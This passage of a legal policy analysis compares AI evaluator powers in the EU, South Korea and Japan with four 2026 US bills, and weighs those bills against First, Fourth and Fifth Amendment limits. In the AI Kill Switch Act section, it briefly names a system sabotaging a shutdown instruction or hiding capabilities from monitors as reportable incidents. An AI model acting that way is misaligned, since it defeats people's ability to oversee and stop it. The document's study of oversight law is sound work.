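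The August powers may have helped secure this access, but Anthropic had made its offer before they began, and the American restrictions had eased in the meantime. The access also went to ENISA, which cannot make demands under Article 92. If Anthropic had kept Mythos out of Europe entirely, the Office would have had little basis for demanding access.

### Powers without enough testers

Critics of the Act object that a right to inspect a model is of little use if the inspectors cannot do much with it. In reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff. Only a little over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

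The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide.

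The objection is strongest for Article 92. A model's weights are useful only to people who can run the model, draw out its hidden abilities and interpret the results, and developers pay such people far more than a public body can. The UK institute's record suggests that skill and money can achieve a lot without the legal power to compel developers.

It is weaker for Article 91, since lawyers and a modest number of engineers can write good questions and spot an evasive answer. The Commission can also bring in outside experts, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office runs a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could prove as valuable as more staff because an employee can point to a document that officials would not have thought to request.

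More testers would not necessarily solve the problem Virkkunen described in November, though. A company that does not know what its agents have done cannot disclose it, even under threat of a large fine.

### South Korea

South Korea's evaluation body also came before its statute. In November 2024 the government opened an AI Safety Institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

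The act lets the Minister of Science and ICT run the institute and lists its work, which includes analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate models. It gives the institute no power to demand anything, so the institute relies on agreements with developers, as CAISI does.

The ministry has the compulsory powers. Developers of models that meet the threshold of 10^26 training operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the ministry the results. If the minister suspects a breach of the act's main duties or receives a complaint, the ministry can demand materials and send officials into a company's offices to inspect records and other items. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. The act does not mention access to a model, and a developer could argue that the power to inspect records does not include running its software.

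The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. In the act as passed, it applies to a company that defies a correction order but not directly to one that refuses to hand over material. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious rights violations.

To find out how a foreign developer had tested a model, the institute would have to persuade the ministry to ask. The largest foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, whom the ministry could contact.

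### Japan

Japan's institute dates from February 2024 and is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use, but the act gave the institute no powers over companies.

The act gave ministries little more power. It requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for those that don't. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies guidance or advice. To force an answer, a ministry has to use another law. The privacy regulator, for example, can demand reports about personal data, which would cover some questions about training sets but not a model's ability to write attack code.

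Japanese officials have long steered companies through requests known as administrative guidance, and companies usually comply. In January 2026 the government asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, warned that legal measures might follow if nothing improved, but the 2025 act contained none she could use. Japan's 1993 Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials to treat a company badly for declining to follow guidance. On paper, that gives Japanese developers clearer protection than American developers have when the White House makes a request.

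## Bills that would give evaluators compulsory powers, and their constitutional limits

Congress could settle most of the arguments over authority by passing a statute, as the EU did for its AI Office. To be useful to an evaluator, the statute would have to cover access to running models as well as documents, set a deadline, and impose a penalty large enough to matter to a large company. Of the four main bills from 2026, only the American AI Security Act would require developers to give their models to a government agency, the NSA, before release.

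### A statute for CAISI without a power to compel

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law. The bill appears to be the committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice this year's funding. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

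CAISI would gain a legal foundation, and a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. It would probably gain no power over a developer that refuses a test, since Roll Call mentions no duty on companies. A broader discussion draft from the same month would have had the center write voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. South Korea's institute has a similar statute and still relies on agreements.

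### Verifiers and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a much more ambitious bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by its release date and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to register, follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.

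The bill gives its strongest access power to private organisations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier could ask for "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else it reasonably needed, and would report at least every six months. Its work would cover models used only inside the company, which the EU's AI Office probably cannot reach. A developer that refused access would risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

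The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and read the unredacted report and its supporting material, but the bill does not mention CAISI or let government staff test a model themselves. A private verifier might lack the clearances needed to determine whether a model could attack a classified system.

Developers would not normally have to wait for any of this before releasing a model, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That term means roughly a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

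The order would begin as a provisional one. The Secretary could issue it on a preliminary determination and, if the danger was urgent enough, without warning. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

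In exchange, the bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another letter like the one Anthropic received on 12 June harder to defend, though Commerce could still argue that it was acting to keep a model from foreign militaries.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to slow or stop a system. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from its monitors, or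 unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

CISA could take sworn testimony and subpoena documents under the bill. As with the 2010 oil spill bill, that wording might not cover working software. The bill would let CISA inspect a company's site only to check that the company has carried out a shutdown order. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but its request to the department would not pause the order.

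Two parts of the bill's definitions could exclude important cases. The bill covers a company that earned at least $500 million from the "technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this exempts a new model until the January after it has earned that much, although regulations might treat a whole model family as one technology. The definitions also exclude incidents during "structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during an internal test with an unreleased model.

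### A model ready for launch under the American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained on the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", in a statement headed Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). The bill he introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, in November would turn the order's review into a legal duty. The four bills compare as follows:

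| | CAISI bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand | No one | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Homeland Security, through CISA | The NSA |
| What | Nothing compulsory | Verifiers: records, staff and systems. Commerce: reports and supporting material | Incident reports, testimony and documents | The model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans |
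| When | Not applicable | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | After release | Before release, and before deploying a substantially modified version |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | The developer may not release the model |
| Can officials delay release? | No | Only by emergency order | No, but they can shut a system down later | Yes, for 30 days and possibly 30 more |

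The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with certain information, before release. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as full access, though the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The rules would need to specify whether the NSA gets a version without safeguards, because the public version might refuse most of the tests.

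The first 30 days end on 31 March. If the NSA finds nothing to change, the developer can launch about a month late. If the NSA needs longer, it can extend the review once, to 30 April. According to MeriTalk, the developer may deploy the model if the government misses its deadline, so an overworked agency could not hold up a launch by doing nothing. But the rules might let the NSA start the 30 days only when it considers the submission complete, which would weaken that protection.

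Carrying out the NSA's recommendations could delay the launch longer than the review itself. A stronger filter against cyberattacks might take two weeks to build, so the developer could launch in mid-April. If the NSA instead wanted certain biological data removed from the training set, the developer might have to retrain the model, which could take months. The 60-day limit applies only to the review, not to the time needed to make these changes.

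A developer that thought the recommendation was wrong would probably sue. The government could argue that a recommendation is only advice, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), where a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion had legal consequences for a dam's operators. Even with that precedent, the developer would have to win before its rivals overtook it, and much of the evidence might be classified.

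A substantial modification after launch would start another review. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after its predecessor went offline in June. A developer releasing models at that pace could spend two months out of every three in review, and would have a strong reason to argue that its changes were minor.

### Prospects after the November elections

None of the four bills has become law, and all expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no part of Obernolte and Trahan's package had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his bill in its remaining weeks. He has more influence than in July because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

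Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats can therefore pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

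Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names New York's RAISE Act among the laws it targets. Her new outline would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the outline would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan might win over more Democrats this way, but developers have wanted a single national rule, and without one they have less reason to accept licensed verifiers.

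In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to give an Energy Department programme detailed information about a system's training and architecture. It would ban deployment by any company that did not comply, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, for a testing process under NIST.

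A statute for CAISI seems the most likely of these to pass in 2027, since it would cost little and nobody on the committee opposed it. Reporting and audit duties seem next most likely because, according to Saxena, both the large developers and safety advocates support them. A compulsory NSA review looks least likely while Trump is president, since he hesitated over even a voluntary version. A major AI incident could quickly change that outlook.

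### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

A statute would solve the problem of authority, and most demands made under it would easily pass the *Morton Salt* test. But the Bill of Rights also limits Congress, and developers would object under at least three of its amendments.

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that forces someone to convey a particular message, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. *Zauderer* allows the government to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

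In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit declined to apply that exception to a California law. The law made large social media companies report to the state attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they dealt with such posts. The state argued that this was factual information about a product, but the court disagreed because the law made companies express a view on politically contested subjects in terms the state had chosen. It found that the reporting rules probably failed strict scrutiny, and in February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce them.

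Three weeks before that ruling, the same court decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, about a California law on children's use of websites. The law required companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit kept this requirement blocked. California had pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the judges did not accept that this exempted the requirement from the First Amendment. The decision is an unfavorable precedent for a law that requires AI developers to assess the dangers of their own systems.

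The FRONTIER Act's reports look constitutionally safer than California's because a model's ability to write attack code is a less political subject than a company's definition of hate speech. The company would also set its own risk thresholds and describe them in its own words. The riskiest part is probably the power to set minimum requirements for those frameworks, if officials used it to make a company endorse a theory of catastrophic risk that its managers reject.

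Challenges to the bill's emergency orders, and petitions under the AI Kill Switch Act, would go to courts in Washington, whose precedents on compelled disclosure are mixed. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule requiring meat labels to show the country of origin. A year later it held that the government could not make manufacturers describe their products as not found to be "conflict free". The most helpful decision for an evaluator is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), which upheld a rule requiring investment managers to report their holdings to the SEC. Disclosure to a regulator alone seemed to the court much less objectionable than compelled speech to the public.

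### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets, because a list of sources would show rivals which data to buy.

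In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI had described its secrets only in general terms and had not shown that a high-level summary would reveal anything specific. The ruling was preliminary, so a company with better evidence might succeed. The law was still in force in September, when Trahan's office listed it among the state laws that the June discussion draft would override.

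The early result is modestly encouraging for H.R. 8094, a U.S. House bill that would have the FTC require public disclosure of information about the training data and algorithms behind AI models. It is more encouraging for a government tester, who need not publish what the developer hands over. A tester who asked for the full list of datasets would learn much more than AB 2013 requires developers to disclose, but xAI's strongest complaint, that competitors will read the answer, would mostly not apply.

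### Trade secrets given to the government

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. The agency could show some of the data to the public and consider it when a competitor applied to sell a similar product.

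The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the statute made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto could not complain about later use.

- From then until September 1978, the statute guaranteed that the agency would keep marked trade secrets confidential. Using or revealing them against that promise could be a taking.

- After September 1978, Congress had spelled out how the agency might use the data. A company that submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell, lost nothing it could reasonably have expected to keep.

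Even in the middle period, the Court would not stop the agency, so Monsanto could only seek compensation afterwards. An AI evaluator is therefore unlikely to commit a taking by examining a trade secret if the government keeps it confidential. The risk of a taking arises when officials publish the secret, pass it to a rival, or change the rules after the company has complied.

Two later cases cast doubt on reading the third period to mean that Congress can attach almost any condition to permission to release a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government may trade for a farmer's property. Releasing software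 to the public is at least as ordinary an activity, though a developer's right to release a hacking tool may be less secure.

The 2026 bills mostly respect this limit. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts non-public information from freedom of information laws. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and exempts verifiers' reports from disclosure. But the FRONTIER Act has no such exemption for the unredacted framework and model reports that developers must send the Under Secretary, so developers would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets in federal law. The simplest fix would be to extend the exemption to the whole act.

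A leak of model weights could destroy most of their value. Compensation would then be billions of dollars, so the government might prefer not to hold the weights. A law that let evaluators work on the developer's own computers would avoid much of this problem.

### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to inspect the working area of an electrical and plumbing business. Although Congress had authorized such inspections, the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. It rejected the argument that companies accept inspection by doing business across state lines.

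The warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant because the inspector does not have to suspect a violation. The inspector can instead show a judge that the visit follows a neutral plan, such as one that covers every factory of a certain kind in turn. An AI inspector could similarly show that the law requires a yearly visit to each developer of a covered model.

The government can inspect businesses in a few closely regulated industries without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows this when the government has a substantial interest, surprise inspections are needed, and the statute limits the time, place and scope of inspections closely enough to replace a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. A court would probably refuse to add AI developers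 too, because they have operated with little regulation for most of their history.

*Patel* also covers demands for records. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on request, and a clerk who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that the hotel must first have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker. A subpoena meets that requirement.

The AI Kill Switch Act's inspection clause does not mention warrants. A court could uphold the clause by interpreting it to require one, or Congress could amend it to let officials apply for a warrant when a company refuses entry. In an emergency, with a system out of control, officials would not need to wait for a warrant.

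The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, but the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would probably count as government agents because developers must hire them and their findings go to the Under Secretary. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of them and strongly encouraged others. The bill should therefore give developers a way to object before they face its daily fines for refusing access. The government has to sue to collect the fines, but they could keep growing while the developer waits for a court hearing.

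The NSA's review under the American AI Security Act does not involve entering a building. It resembles a drug company sending its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, which a court would be less likely to call a search. A developer could still argue that access to its internal systems goes well beyond handing over a product sample.

### Censorship or product regulation

The largest constitutional dispute would be about delaying release. A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before it happens, and American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishing speech afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers keep publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

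Developers would argue that a language model is made of text, produces text, and is how millions of people now find information. Releasing open weights also resembles publishing a file. The 1999 ruling in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, later withdrawn, treated code as speech and its licensing as a prior restraint. Review by an agency with a classified test and broad discretion is also close to what the rule against prior restraints was meant to prevent, because no one outside the agency can tell whether it held a model back for its hacking ability or its political answers.

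They would rely most on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It allowed film review only if the censor acted within a short fixed time, went to court itself to stop a film, and left the final decision to a judge who would rule promptly. The American AI Security Act meets part of this test, since the NSA has a deadline and the developer is free to proceed if the NSA misses it. But the developer, not the NSA, would apparently have to go to court to challenge a recommendation.

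The government would answer that these powers regulate conduct rather than speech. It reviews new drugs and aircraft for safety before sale, and that is not generally considered censorship. It would add that an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is doing something, even if it produces text in the process. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports this view. The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because of what the program did. In January 2025, the Supreme Court likewise relied on the risk to users' data, rather than the content of the videos, when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok.

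Both sides are partly right, and the answer probably depends on the danger being tested. The government's argument is strong for tests of whether a model can attack a network, because they concern what the model does. Tests involving biological weapons are a harder case, because the harm comes from a person reading the model's answer. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case once similar information appeared elsewhere, and no higher court settled the question. A review for bias or misinformation would very likely be unconstitutional.

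Courts also apply a less strict test to permit systems that do not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in a park without the *Freedman* safeguards. A 30-day review could qualify for this test if its criteria were published and unrelated to the opinions a model expresses. I expect a 60-day review would be harder to defend, because products in this market change every quarter.

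### The safest demands

Requiring developers to give an agency confidential, factual reports carries the least constitutional risk. Congress could ask what computing power a developer used, which tests it ran, what they found and who has access to the weights. Companies already answer similar questions in securities filings and industrial surveys, and the answers don't require them to give an opinion. A subpoena for existing records is nearly as safe, as long as the company can challenge it in court before complying.

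Supervised testing of a model is probably also lawful if the statute expressly authorizes it. The demand should cover only versions the developer already has, including any without safeguards, because requiring engineers to build a new version invites a First Amendment claim. It should also let the company keep the weights on its own machines. Officials who want to enter a data centre should have a warrant procedure to use if the company refuses.

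Requiring public disclosure is riskier, especially for dataset lists, and so is requiring a company to rate its own products on a scale that officials wrote. Requiring a developer to wait for permission before launching a model is the riskiest. Congress could improve the review's chances in court by limiting it to cyberattacks and weapons, publishing as much of the standard as security allows, and making the NSA ask a judge before it holds a model past the deadline. The FRONTIER Act already requires the court to set a schedule within 10 days of a suit over a final emergency order, and the same rule would suit launch disputes.
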